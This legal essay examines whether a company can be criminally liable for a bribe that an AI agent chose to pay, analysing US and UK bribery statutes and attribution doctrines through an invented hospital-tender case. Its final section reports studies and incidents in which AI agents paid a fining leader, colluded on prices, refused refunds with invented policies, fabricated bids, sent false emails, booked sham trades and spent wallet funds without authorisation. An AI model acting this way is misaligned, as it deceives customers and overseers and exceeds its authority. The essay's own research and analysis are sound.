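# Corporate criminal intent when an AI agent, and no employee, decided to pay a bribe

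## How can a company have a criminal state of mind?

Corporate criminal liability allows a court to convict a company of a crime, separately from the people who work for it. Bribery is one such crime, and it requires intent, because whether a payment to an official is a bribe depends on the purpose behind it. Courts have always looked for that purpose in a human being, usually an employee or a director. But an AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions such as making payments. It may make a payment that outwardly looks exactly like a bribe, even though no employee decided on it.

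In an invented example, the tender case, a medical supplier wants a contract with a state hospital. It gives an AI agent a payment account and the goal of winning the contract. The agent pays a $40,000 "consulting fee" to a firm that the hospital's procurement official owns, and the supplier wins. The five versions of this case differ only in what people at the supplier knew and wanted.

1. The unforeseen payment: nobody at the supplier foresaw that the AI agent might pay an official.
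2. The sales employee: a mid-level sales employee set the AI agent's goal, wanting the official to be paid.
3. The senior manager: a senior manager set the goal, with the same wish.
4. The scattered facts: an engineer had seen such payments in testing, a clerk saw the invoice, and a salesman knew who owned the firm that received the money. None of them knew the rest.
5. The ignored warning: a senior manager heard that such a payment was highly likely and chose not to look.

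No one in these cases instructed the AI agent to pay the official. Even the sales employee and the senior manager who wanted him paid left the AI agent to find the payee, the amount and the pretext. Each of them was the deployer, the person who decides to use an AI agent and sets its goal, limits and spending authority.

### Acts and states of mind

Most serious crimes involve both an act, here the transfer of $40,000, and mens rea, the state of mind the offence requires. According to Diamantis (2020) in *The Body Corporate*, the act connects a harm to whoever caused it, and the state of mind determines whether that person is to blame. If someone trips over an extension cord, the person who laid it caused the fall, but is culpable only if they knew, or should have known, that somebody might walk there. Documents and witnesses can show an act directly, but a court has to infer a state of mind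 from the circumstances. The supplier's bank statement, for example, would show the same transfer in all five versions of the tender case.

Diamantis ranks four states of mind from least to most blameworthy: negligence, recklessness, knowledge and purpose. The usual American definitions come from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted and many states have drawn on. A person acts with purpose when they aim to bring about the result, as the sales employee aims to get the official paid. They act with knowledge when they are practically certain of the result, whether or not they want it. A deployer who started the AI agent sure that it would pay the official, but not wanting it to, would have knowledge without purpose. A person is reckless when they see a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. They are negligent when they fail to see a risk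 that a reasonable person would have seen, and that failure departs grossly from ordinary care.

On this scale, the unforeseen payment involves negligence at most. Whether it involves even negligence depends on how well people in the supplier's position understood, when they deployed the AI agent, that such software might pay an official.

The ignored warning is harder to classify because the senior manager was not certain, and so lacked knowledge in the strict sense. American courts accept wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if he believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. Wilful blindness does not obviously substitute for purpose, since a manager can avoid confirming a bribe without wanting one to be paid. Because bribery requires a wrongful purpose, that difference may decide the case.

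### Why a company needs rules of attribution

A company has no brain to hold any of these states. As Diamantis recounts, the Missouri Supreme Court reasoned this way in 1852 when it said that a bank had no tongue, no hands and "no mind, heart or soul". Modern courts reach the opposite result through attribution, the legal step of treating an act or a state of mind as the company's own. Lord Hoffmann gave the classic account in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission*, a 1995 appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council in London. He said there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. To say that a company cannot do something means that, under those rules, nobody's act would count as the company doing it. Worthington (2015), in *Agents Behaving Badly*, remarked that any modern discussion of the subject begins with this analysis.

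On Hoffmann's view, a court has to find a person whose state of mind a rule assigns to the supplier, not a mind belonging to the supplier itself. This is difficult in the tender case because there may be no such person.

Rules of attribution can make a company liable in two ways. Under vicarious liability, the company answers for someone else's wrong. If a delivery driver is at fault for running over a cyclist, the driver's employer pays the damages, even if it did nothing wrong itself and whatever the driver's rank. The second way is to treat a particular person's state of mind as the company's own. If the managing director decides to bribe a minister, that decision counts as the company's, and the company answers for its own crime. Rank matters greatly here, because few people are senior enough for their thoughts to count as the company's.

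American criminal law starts from the first idea and borrows from the second. The US rule is vicarious in form, but since a 1909 Supreme Court decision it has attributed the employee's knowledge and purposes to the company, as well as the employee's acts. Thomas points out in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* that a company therefore cannot be guilty unless a single individual could be. Prosecutors need not charge or convict that individual, but one person must satisfy every element of the crime.

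Under present law, the AI agent could hardly be that individual, because vicarious liability needs a wrongdoer whom the law recognises, and software has no legal personality. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practitioners and academics, issued a non-binding statement on private law in July 2026. According to the Solicitors Journal, the group found vicarious liability difficult to apply directly to AI systems, though an employer may still be liable when a human employee's use of AI causes harm. On criminal law, Slabe (2026) writes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that both the American and the English rules need a human with a guilty mind, and that an AI is neither an employee nor a senior manager.

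### One rule for two questions

Courts use one rule to decide both whether a company committed an act and whether it had the required state of mind, although these are separate questions. In Diamantis's example of bribery, the same analysis determines whether the company paid an official and whether it had a corrupt motive. When American courts first began to convict companies, they attributed only employees' acts to them, so they could convict them only of strict liability crimes, which have no mental element. The 1909 decision allowed courts to attribute employees' thoughts as well. Diamantis argues that lawyers then lost sight of the fact that they were using one doctrine to settle two questions.

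For most of the following century the merger caused few problems in bribery cases, because the employee who paid the bribe was generally also the one who meant to, so identifying that employee answered both questions. In the tender case, the sales employee has the corrupt purpose, but the AI agent made the payment, and no court has so far recognised a state of mind in an AI agent. If nobody foresaw the payment, then no human intended it.

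Diamantis thinks the existing US rule defines a company's mind too broadly and what he calls its body too narrowly. The mind includes the thoughts of even the most junior clerk or an employee who defies orders, while the body includes only individual employees and leaves out other things inside a company that cause harm, such as algorithms. He would count as part of the body any aspect, mechanism or feature of a company that causes harm. An AI agent with a payment account easily fits that description. He replies to the worry that this would make companies guilty of everything by pointing out that a conviction would still require a culpable state of mind as well as harm. A court that followed him could therefore hold that the supplier paid the official's firm but acquit the supplier because it lacked that state of mind.

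A court might reach the same answer on the act without a new theory, by treating the AI agent as a tool that somebody used. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit did something like this on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute about a web browser whose AI assistant could navigate Amazon's site for its user. The question was who "accesses" a computer under the federal anti-hacking statute. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the judges answered that it is the user, not the AI tool. The law firm ZwillGen quotes them as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". By the same reasoning, the supplier, or the employee who deployed the AI agent, made the $40,000 payment.

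The analogy is far from perfect. The assistant was helping a person navigate a website, while the supplier's AI agent picked the payee by itself. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling* reports that the judges left open whether more autonomous systems might lead to a different result. Even a perfect analogy would settle only who paid, because what a tool does doesn't establish its owner's purpose.

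### The three doctrines

Three competing doctrines determine whether a company has a corrupt state of mind. Under respondeat superior, the US rule, a company is liable for a crime that its employee or legal agent (a person with authority to act for another, such as a sales representative) committed within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Under the identification doctrine, the English common-law rule, only the state of mind of people who are the company's "directing mind and will" counts as the company's. Under collective knowledge, an American doctrine, a company is treated as knowing everything its employees collectively know.

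The English rule is very narrow. Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption organisation, cites a 2018 fraud case in which even the chief executive of a large company did not count as its directing mind. Parliament has since added a broader rule, the senior-manager test. From 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes a company liable for any offence that a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Day One Latest Antibribery and Corruption Developments in the UK and US*.

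The sales employee and the senior manager in the tender case want the same thing, so any difference between their two versions comes from rank, which matters a lot in England and very little in the United States. The scattered facts test collective knowledge. Adding up what the engineer, the clerk and the salesman knew gives a fairly complete picture of a bribe, but none of them wanted one. Saying that the supplier wanted one also requires collective intent, the claim that a company can have a guilty purpose that no single employee had. Courts have mostly refused to accept that claim.

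Thomas finds it perverse that people blame an organisation most readily when wrongdoing is spread through it and cannot be traced to one person, yet respondeat superior works worst in those cases. He expects machine learning to widen this gap between blame and liability, as companies pass more decisions to systems with no single offender to trace.

### What courts and prosecutors have done so far

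No court or prosecutor appears to have dealt with a bribe that an AI agent decided to pay. English-language news up to early December 2026 seems to contain no report of such a case, though there could be one reported only in another language or unpublicized in the files of the UK Serious Fraud Office.

Civil law is little more developed. A contributor to the Solicitors Journal, writing in August 2026 about AI agents that cause loss, found no court case directly on point. One of the closest was *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore decision about trading software that concluded contracts at roughly 250 times the market rate with no human involved. The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind at the time of writing the program. That approach makes sense for deterministic software, which does what its programmer specified, but it is little help with an AI agent whose developers had never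 heard of the hospital or its procurement official.

AI agents have spent money without permission, but there are no reports of one paying an official. Grigera Naón (2026) describes in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* how an internal OpenAI research model used a cryptocurrency wallet without authorisation on 26 June 2026 to pay the fees for testing an app. The tokens had little real-world value. By the time Mawson (2026) wrote *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. The kinds she lists include financial transactions, deleted files and cyber intrusions, but not bribery.

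Officials have had to consider an AI agent's intent in hacking incidents. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Tucker (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that the FBI had announced no investigation by late September. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would go after people who build such models in order to commit crimes. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an AI agent does something intentionally, this will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". A bribery case would involve the same search for a human purpose.

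On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that use AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence". This guidance is the closest thing to an official position on corporate intent. Robinson (2026) reported in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors that using AI does not change the elements of an offence. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not create criminal liability on its own, and handing a task to a system does not protect the company from liability. Ordinary principles apply where responsible personnel took part with the required mental state, which Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, summarised as wilful participation and wilful blindness.

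The guidance creates no new legal obligations. Applying it to the tender case, prosecutors would decline to charge bribery over the unforeseen payment and would closely scrutinise the sales employee and the senior manager who wanted the official paid. The manager who ignored the warning could be liable only if wilful blindness is enough for the offence. Nobody in the scattered-facts version took part with a corrupt state of mind, so a prosecutor would need some other theory to charge the supplier. Poor controls alone would not provide one. Blanche added that, under most statutes, prosecutors can judge a company's controls deficient without establishing its mental state.

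## What must someone intend for a payment to be a bribe?

The mental state that prosecutors must establish to charge the bribe itself depends on the statute, which in turn depends on who employs the official. If the hospital in the tender case belongs to a foreign government, an American supplier faces the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) and a British supplier faces section 6 of the UK's *Bribery Act 2010*. If an American state or city runs the hospital, the main federal statute is section 666 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. For a federal hospital, such as one for veterans, it is section 201 of the same title.

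These statutes are easier to understand without the AI agent. Suppose a human sales representative at the supplier picked the official's firm and sent it the $40,000.

### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

Congress passed the FCPA in 1977. Its rule for companies with securities registered in the United States is the U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers*, which also covers those companies' officers, directors, employees and agents. Parallel provisions cover other American businesses, as well as foreigners who act on US territory. The offence has five main elements:

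- The defendant pays, offers, promises or authorises the payment of anything of value.
- The recipient is a foreign official, or is someone else and the defendant knows that the money will go to an official.
- The defendant acts "corruptly".
- The purpose is to influence an official decision, to induce the official to breach a duty, or to secure an improper advantage.
- The defendant does this in order to obtain or retain business.

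Prosecutors must usually also show some use of the mails or interstate commerce, and an email or an international bank transfer would normally do.

Documents would prove much of the case against the sales representative. The bank statement shows the payment, and a company register shows who owns the firm. The procurement official probably counts as a foreign official, because the definition includes employees of a government's agencies and instrumentalities. Whether the representative paid to influence the award depends on what he intended. The contract is good evidence that the supplier wanted business, but it doesn't show that the representative meant the fee to help win it.

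The statute's exceptions don't help him much either. A payment to speed up a "routine governmental action", such as issuing a visa, is lawful, but the definition expressly excludes decisions to award business. The statute also provides two defenses, but neither covers a $40,000 fee for no real work. The defendant must prove that the written law of the official's country allowed the payment, or that it was a reasonable expense, such as travel, directly related to demonstrating a product or performing a contract.

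Because the money went to a firm, prosecutors would probably rely on the rule for payments through third parties. Under that rule in the U.S. Code, the payer must know that all or part of the money will reach an official. A person knows of a circumstance if he is aware of it or firmly believes in it. He also knows of it if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. So a representative who saw strong signs that the official owned the firm could not protect himself by not reading the register. But he would lack knowledge if he sincerely believed that the firm was independent, even if that belief was foolish.

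This definition is close to wilful blindness, but its wording does not require anyone to have deliberately avoided the truth. The high-probability rule applies only to the existence of a circumstance, such as who owns a firm. For a future result, the statute requires awareness or a firm belief that it is "substantially certain to occur", and whether an AI agent will pay that firm next month looks more like a result. The manager in the ignored-warning version, who heard only that a payment was highly likely, could therefore argue that he did not know about it even in the FCPA's extended sense.

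Knowledge also replaces only part of the mental element in a third-party case, since the payer must still have acted corruptly. The statutory wording leaves some doubt about whether the payer must also intend to influence the official, or need only know that the middleman will pass the money on for that purpose.

Under the FCPA, an individual faces prison or a criminal fine only for violating the Act "willfully", which courts generally take to mean that he knew he was doing something unlawful, even if he had never heard of the FCPA. The penalty provisions for companies omit the word. To convict the supplier, prosecutors would need to prove a corrupt purpose but not that anyone knew the payment was illegal. The difference matters little in practice, because people who corruptly pay officials usually know that they shouldn't. But a company can in principle be guilty because of what an employee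 did, even if the employee could not be criminally punished under the FCPA.

### Bribes to American officials

The U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses* (section 201) makes it a crime to corruptly give, offer or promise a federal official anything of value, directly or indirectly, with intent to influence an official act. The maximum sentence is fifteen years. Awarding a hospital contract is an official act, so if the sales representative had paid a procurement officer at a veterans' hospital, the argument would again be about why he paid.

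The same section contains a lesser offence, the illegal gratuity, with a maximum sentence of two years. It covers giving something to an official "for or because of" an official act, and its text does not include the word "corruptly". The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2044 Particular Elements* says the defendant need only have acted "knowingly and purposefully" and not by mistake. A representative who sent the money as a thank-you, with no thought of changing the official's mind, could be guilty of this offence but not of bribery. He must still have paid because of the official act, so a court has to ask why he paid.

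The U.S. Code's *Theft or bribery concerning programs receiving Federal funds* (2018), section 666, covers bribes to agents of state and local governments and of other organisations that receive federal money. The payer must corruptly give, offer or agree to give something of value with intent to influence or reward the agent. The recipient can be "any person", so it does not matter that the money went to the official's firm. The organisation must receive more than $10,000 a year in federal benefits, and the business at stake must be worth at least $5,000. The statute does not cover genuine fees paid in the usual course of business, so the representative's lawyer would argue that the consulting was real.

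Most of these elements require no particular state of mind. The Third Circuit's *Elements of Offenses*, a set of model jury instructions from a federal appeals court, tells jurors that the defendant need not have known about the federal money. Its commentary cites *Fischer v. United States*, a 2000 Supreme Court case in which Medicare payments to a hospital satisfied the funding requirement. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the official accepted the bribe, that it affected the decision, or even that he could do what the payer wanted. They do have to prove that the payer meant, at least in part, to influence him. Without that intent, a payment is not a crime just because it happens to sway an official.

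In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that section 666 covers bribes but not gratuities for past acts. A bribe requires a corrupt state of mind and an intent to influence or be influenced. Any agreement between the official and the payer must come before the official act, even if the money comes later. In 2013 the city of Portage, Indiana, bought five rubbish trucks from a local dealer for about $1.1 million. The next year the dealer gave the mayor, James Snyder, a cheque for $13,000. Prosecutors thought it was a reward for the contracts, and Snyder said it was for consulting. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three.

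Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought that the statute's word "rewarded" plainly covered gratuities and that "corruptly" excluded the harmless ones. *Snyder* concerned an official who took money, but the Third Circuit commentary says that courts should read the giver's offence the same way. In the tender case the payment came before the award, so *Snyder* does not prevent a charge under section 666. If the representative had paid only afterwards, with no earlier promise, section 666 would not apply, although state or local law might.

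### What "corruptly" means

None of these American statutes defines "corruptly". The Supreme Court's best-known discussion of the word comes from a case about shredding documents. In October 2001, as regulators began to investigate the energy company Enron, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, repeatedly reminded staff to follow the firm's policy on destroying files, and they destroyed many. Prosecutors charged the firm under a statute against "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuading another person to withhold documents from an official proceeding.

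The judge in Arthur Andersen's trial told the jury that "corruptly" meant having an improper purpose, which included an intent to "impede" official fact-finding. The jury could convict if an agent of the firm, such as a partner, had that intent while acting within the scope of the job, according to *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The instructions also allowed a conviction even if Andersen honestly believed that its conduct was lawful. The jury deadlocked after seven days, then found the firm guilty three days later.

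In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the firm's conviction. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that people normally associate "corruptly" with what is "wrongful, immoral, depraved, or evil", and "knowingly" with awareness. He concluded that only someone conscious of wrongdoing could knowingly and corruptly persuade another. The word "impede" in the jury instructions was too broad because it covered innocent people, such as a mother who gets in the government's way by suggesting that her son use his right to silence.

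It is doubtful how much of this carries over to bribery. Rehnquist based the awareness requirement on the word "knowingly", which came before "corruptly" in the Andersen statute. In a footnote, he said that analogies with two other obstruction statutes were inexact because they contain "corruptly" alone. The FCPA, section 201 and section 666 also use "corruptly" without "knowingly" before it, so the same caution should apply to them. The Court also expressly left the outer limits of the requirement undecided.

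Another reason Rehnquist gave for reading the statute narrowly was that persuading someone is innocuous in itself. This applies only partly to bribery, since paying an official to change his decision is hardly innocuous. But paying a consultant is innocuous in itself, and the payment in the tender case is, on its face, a payment to a consultant.

In 2013, eight years after *Arthur Andersen*, the Third Circuit revised its instruction on the giver's offence under section 666 without mentioning consciousness of wrongdoing. Under that instruction, a person acts corruptly if he acts knowingly and intentionally with the purpose of bringing about something unlawful, or of achieving a lawful result by influencing the official. Suppose the sales representative sincerely thought that bidders were allowed to win over an official by hiring the official's firm. If *Arthur Andersen* governs, that belief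 might mean he did not act corruptly, but it probably would not help him under the Third Circuit's instruction, because he meant to influence the official.

Lawyers can disagree about that representative, but this matters less when an AI agent makes the payment, because both readings of "corruptly" require a purpose. A person who never meant to influence the official satisfies neither reading.

### The UK Bribery Act 2010

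The Bribery Act does not use the word "corruptly". Under section 6, a person bribes a foreign public official if he gives, offers or promises an advantage, intending both to influence the official in that capacity and to obtain or retain business or a business advantage. This is an offence only if the written law that applies to the official neither permits nor requires him to be influenced in this way. The prosecution does not have to prove dishonesty, or that anyone expected the official to do anything improper. The sales representative would be guilty even if he believed that his company's equipment was the best and that the fee would only help the official to see it.

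Section 1 of the *Bribery Act 2010* sets out the general offence, which has two forms. The Act's official notes explain that case 1 concerns an advantage intended to bring about, or reward, another person's improper performance of a function. Under the Act, performance is improper if it breaches an expectation of good faith or impartiality, or one that arises from a position of trust. The standard is what a reasonable person in the United Kingdom would expect, even for work done entirely abroad. Where UK law does not govern that work, a court must disregard local custom unless written law permits or requires it. A representative therefore could not defend himself by saying that every bidder in that country pays.

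In case 2 the payer commits the offence if he gives, offers or promises the advantage knowing or believing that accepting it would itself be improper, whatever his purpose. A procurement official who takes private money from a bidder while judging the bids has arguably stopped being impartial as soon as he accepts it. If the payer understood that, the prosecution would not need to show that he wanted anything in return.

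Case 2 is the clearest exception to the rule that a bribery offence requires a purpose, but the person with the required knowledge or belief must also be the one who gives, offers or promises the advantage, directly or through a third party. When an AI agent picks the payee, a prosecutor has to explain how the person with that knowledge or belief gave the money.

Two other sections of the Act do not solve the problem. Section 14 makes a senior officer guilty if he consented to or connived at the company's bribery, which could describe the manager who ignored the warning. But it applies only after prosecutors have proved the company's own offence, so they cannot use it to establish the intent that the company lacks. Section 7 makes a company liable for failing to prevent bribery, but only if an associated person would be guilty under section 1 or section 6.

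### Knowing about a bribe without wanting one

Suppose the human version of the case also involves an accountant. She knows that the official owns the firm and is judging the bids, and she realises that he should not be taking the money. She does not care who wins the contract, and releases the $40,000 only because the invoice is due. The sales representative, who wants to influence the official, could be guilty under whichever of these statutes applies. The accountant knows everything the representative knows but does not share his purpose.

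| Offence | What the payer must have in mind | Is the accountant's knowledge enough? |
|---|---|---|
| FCPA, payment to an official | A corrupt purpose of influencing the official to win or keep business | No |
| FCPA, payment through a third party | Knowledge that money will reach an official, and a corrupt state of mind | Only for the knowledge element |
| Section 201, bribery | A corrupt intent to influence an official act | No |
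| Section 201, gratuity | Giving knowingly, for or because of an official act | Doubtful, since she paid because of the invoice |
| Section 666 | A corrupt intent to influence or reward | No |
| Bribery Act, section 6 | Intent to influence the official and to gain business | Probably not |
| Bribery Act, section 1, case 1 | Intent to induce or reward improper performance | Probably not |
| Bribery Act, section 1, case 2 | Knowledge or belief that acceptance would be improper | Yes |

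The answers for section 6 and case 1 are only probable because English law lets a jury find intention where a defendant saw a result as virtually certain, a rule developed in murder cases. The accountant might also be guilty of helping the representative, but her guilt would then depend on his offence, which in turn depends on his purpose.

Her position is roughly the best prosecutors could hope for in the scattered-facts version of the tender case. The three employees' combined knowledge might satisfy the knowledge element of the FCPA's third-party rule, but it would not amount to a corrupt purpose.

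In an ordinary bribery trial this gap rarely leads to an acquittal, because juries infer purpose from conduct. If a sales representative seeks out a firm owned by the official judging his bid, invents a consultancy and sends $40,000 during the tender, there are few innocent explanations. His choice of payee is strong evidence of what he wanted. In the tender case the AI agent made that choice, so a jury cannot draw the same inference about anyone at the supplier.

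## Do AI agents make improper payments without being told to?

The tender case assumes that an AI agent might pay an official without being told to. Experiments suggest that some AI agents would do something similar. In one simulated game, AI agents running on an OpenAI model sometimes paid the player who had the power to fine them, while those running on an Anthropic model almost never did. In other experiments, AI agents fixed prices, refused refunds and inflated their sales. These results are weaker evidence about bribery, because an AI agent that fixes prices might still not pay an official.

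### Paying the player who sets the fines

The most direct evidence comes from *When Transparency Backfires*, in which Baltaji and Varshney (2026) had groups of five AI agents play a version of a game first designed to study corruption among humans. They ran it 4,320 times, with each group using either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. In each of 15 rounds, every player received ten points and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which was multiplied by a fixed factor and split equally among all five. The group earned most if everyone contributed, but each player could earn more by free riding, which meant keeping its own points while still taking a share of the pool. One player, the leader, could fine the others.

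In some of the games, players could also send points to one another, including to the leader, with a short private note. The leader could accept a player's points and still fine that player, so a payment guaranteed nothing. The instructions told every player to maximise its own total earnings and listed the other players as possible recipients, but never mentioned bribes.

In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, free riders who offered the leader points received much smaller fines than free riders who did not. These are the average fines, in points, when offers were private:

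| Leader's instructions | Fine without an offer | Fine with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group first if the two conflict | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Even leaders instructed to put the group first were lenient towards players who paid. The players chose whether to make an offer, so the table shows a correlation, and something else about the paying players may explain part of the difference. But the players' later behaviour also looks like bribery. Players who made an offer and escaped a fine kept offering points and contributing nothing in 75% to 83% of cases. When the leader rejected an offer, the player put more into the pool in the next round.

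Players in the Claude Haiku 5.5 groups hardly ever offered the leader anything. When one did, the leader usually fined that player at least as heavily as everyone else. Both models had the same instructions and the same opportunity to pay, so whether a supplier's AI agent pays anyone could depend on which model the supplier chooses.

Baltaji and Varshney also tested whether disclosure would stop the payments. In half of the games, players could see what everyone had contributed, who had offered the leader points, whether the leader had accepted, and whom the leader had fined. In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, offers quadrupled under leaders instructed only to maximise their own earnings and tripled under the others. In another version, they added a scripted player who contributed nothing and offered the leader one point in every round. Disclosure then increased the other players' offers nine- to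 sixteenfold. But offers without disclosure averaged at most 0.05 points a round, so even after the increase players offered no more than about half a point of their ten.

The researchers suggest that disclosure showed players that others were paying and getting away with it. Audits might still deter an AI agent from bribery, since nobody in the game could punish the leader and an exposed payment led to no investigation.

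Paying was also much easier in the game than in the tender case, where the supplier's AI agent had to find out that the official owned a firm and then invent a consultancy. In the game, the leader was on a list of possible recipients, and no rule prohibited the payment. The players were told to return their choices without explanation, so a reader can only infer their reasons from the payments and the notes.

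### Corruption in simulated governments

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had AI agents play public institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, in three invented systems of government: a centrally planned state, a mixed economy with an elected legislature, and a federal system with separate branches. They ran each of six models about ten times in each system. Another AI model then read the transcripts and flagged corruption. A run counted as corrupt if it contained at least one sufficiently serious passage in any of eight categories, including bribery, embezzlement, fraud and favouritism.

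Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced corruption in none of ten runs in the mixed economy, one of ten in the centrally planned state and six of ten in the federal system. GPT-5 mini's rates were 30%, 75% and 42%, respectively. One small model from the Chinese Qwen family produced corruption in every run under every system. Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that government structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt nearly everywhere. Ten runs are few to base this on, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude's six out of ten is 26% to 88%.

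These percentages combine bribery with seven other categories, and the researchers did not report it separately. A flagged passage also does not always describe something an AI agent did. One published example of bribery is a sentence about fuel smugglers who bribe transport officers. The AI agents played institutions, not smugglers, so this passage seems to describe corruption elsewhere in the simulated country. Human annotators checked 200 passages and agreed with 82% of those that the judging model had flagged, but they rated only the presence and severity of corruption, not its type.

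Vedanta and Kumaraguru also tried safeguards, including a charter that banned bribes. They report that safeguards helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe cases, though they give no separate figures for the charter. The study supports a fairly general worry about giving AI agents authority over public money, but it is less informative about the supplier's agent, which was bidding for a government contract and held no public office.

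### Refused refunds and fixed prices

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in realistic business settings, on the 2026 study *Robber Bots*. They had 20 commercial models run a vending machine business for a simulated year, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. In some experiments an AI agent worked alone, and in others four competed in the same market and could email each other. Each agent started with $500 and had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and gave them no instructions about cutting legal or ethical corners.

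Some AI agents refused refunds by calling defects normal variation or by inventing company policies. Others agreed on prices with competitors. Three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member discovered another was undercutting the agreed prices.

Soltes and Jung also read the AI agents' reasoning logs, the text a model writes while reaching a decision. The simulation charged for this text, so deliberation cost money. The logs showed that the agents weighed refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately to increase profit. He thinks the logs can sometimes read like mens rea, although whether software can have legal intent is a separate question. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*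 (2026) reports that in an earlier run of the vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 observed in its reasoning that "my pricing coordination worked".

*Robber Bots* gives examples of misconduct but does not report how common it was. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents sent each other misaligned emails in the same competitive simulation. They classified an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, collusion or a false statement of fact, and 12.6% of the 2,583 emails from 13 models met that definition. About two thirds of the misaligned emails were false statements and about a fifth involved collusion, so collusion appeared in a little under 3% of all emails. Each of the 20 simulated years had at least one misaligned email. The study did not count refunds, so it remains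 unclear how often the AI agents wrongly refused one.

The rate for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. Models that earned more when running a business alone were no more or less likely to send such emails, so a supplier could not assume that a more capable model would behave better.

Li and colleagues also looked for intent in the reasoning, and found less than Soltes's remarks suggest. They had reasoning for 218 misaligned emails, and it explicitly confirmed intent in only 33 of them, mostly cases of collusion. In their main analysis, it confirmed intent in none of the 131 false statements, some of which were probably mistakes. But the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some intent. In 69 other cases, the email looked innocent but the reasoning showed that the AI agent knew it was misrepresenting something. The two studies are compatible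 on price-fixing, at least, because some AI agents wrote that they were planning it.

The AI agents' false statements included 137 claims about past payments, all of which they could have checked with a banking tool. In 73% of these cases, the AI agent had looked at its account within the previous simulated day. If AI agents often misdescribe payments for no apparent reason, the false label on the $40,000 "consulting fee" gives a prosecutor much weaker evidence that the AI agent was hiding a bribe than the same label written by a sales representative usually would.

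### Tests on newer models

Newer models have also misbehaved in the vending simulation. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and finished with a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it also broke 11 agreements with competitors, and that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and then immediately undercut them.

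GPT-6 Astra came closer to making an improper payment in *CoffeeBench* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents run companies in a simulated coffee trade. The researchers gave two coffee roasters a revenue target. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, each sold the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each company booked $30,000 of revenue, but neither was better off. Two GPT-6 Astra agents made similar trades when the target was net income.

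GPT-6 Astra proposed the same kind of trade when Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other company, but Claude refused because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in most of their runs, though each pairing had only three runs.

These trades resemble accounting fraud more than bribery. But like the consulting fee, they look like ordinary business on paper and serve no commercial purpose except to reach a goal that a human set. The other company's refusal prevented the misconduct in *CoffeeBench*, but the official's refusal in the tender case would not necessarily protect the supplier, because the bribery statutes also cover offers.

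### From simulations to the tender case

All the money in these experiments was simulated. When AI agents have handled real money, some of the failures have been more mundane than bribery. Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine, which had lost money by the end of the month, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). In a test at the Wall Street Journal's offices, an AI agent that started with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The OpenAI research model that used a cryptocurrency wallet without authorisation in June 2026 is a better parallel to bribery, since it spent the money to get its task done. But it was paying testing fees, and nothing suggests that it was trying to influence anyone.

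The instructions in the experiments also differ from those a careful company would write. The instructions for the vending businesses set a profit goal but no rules of conduct, whereas a medical supplier might well tell its AI agent not to pay officials. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that even seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions substantially changed how far AI agents raised prices above the competitive level.

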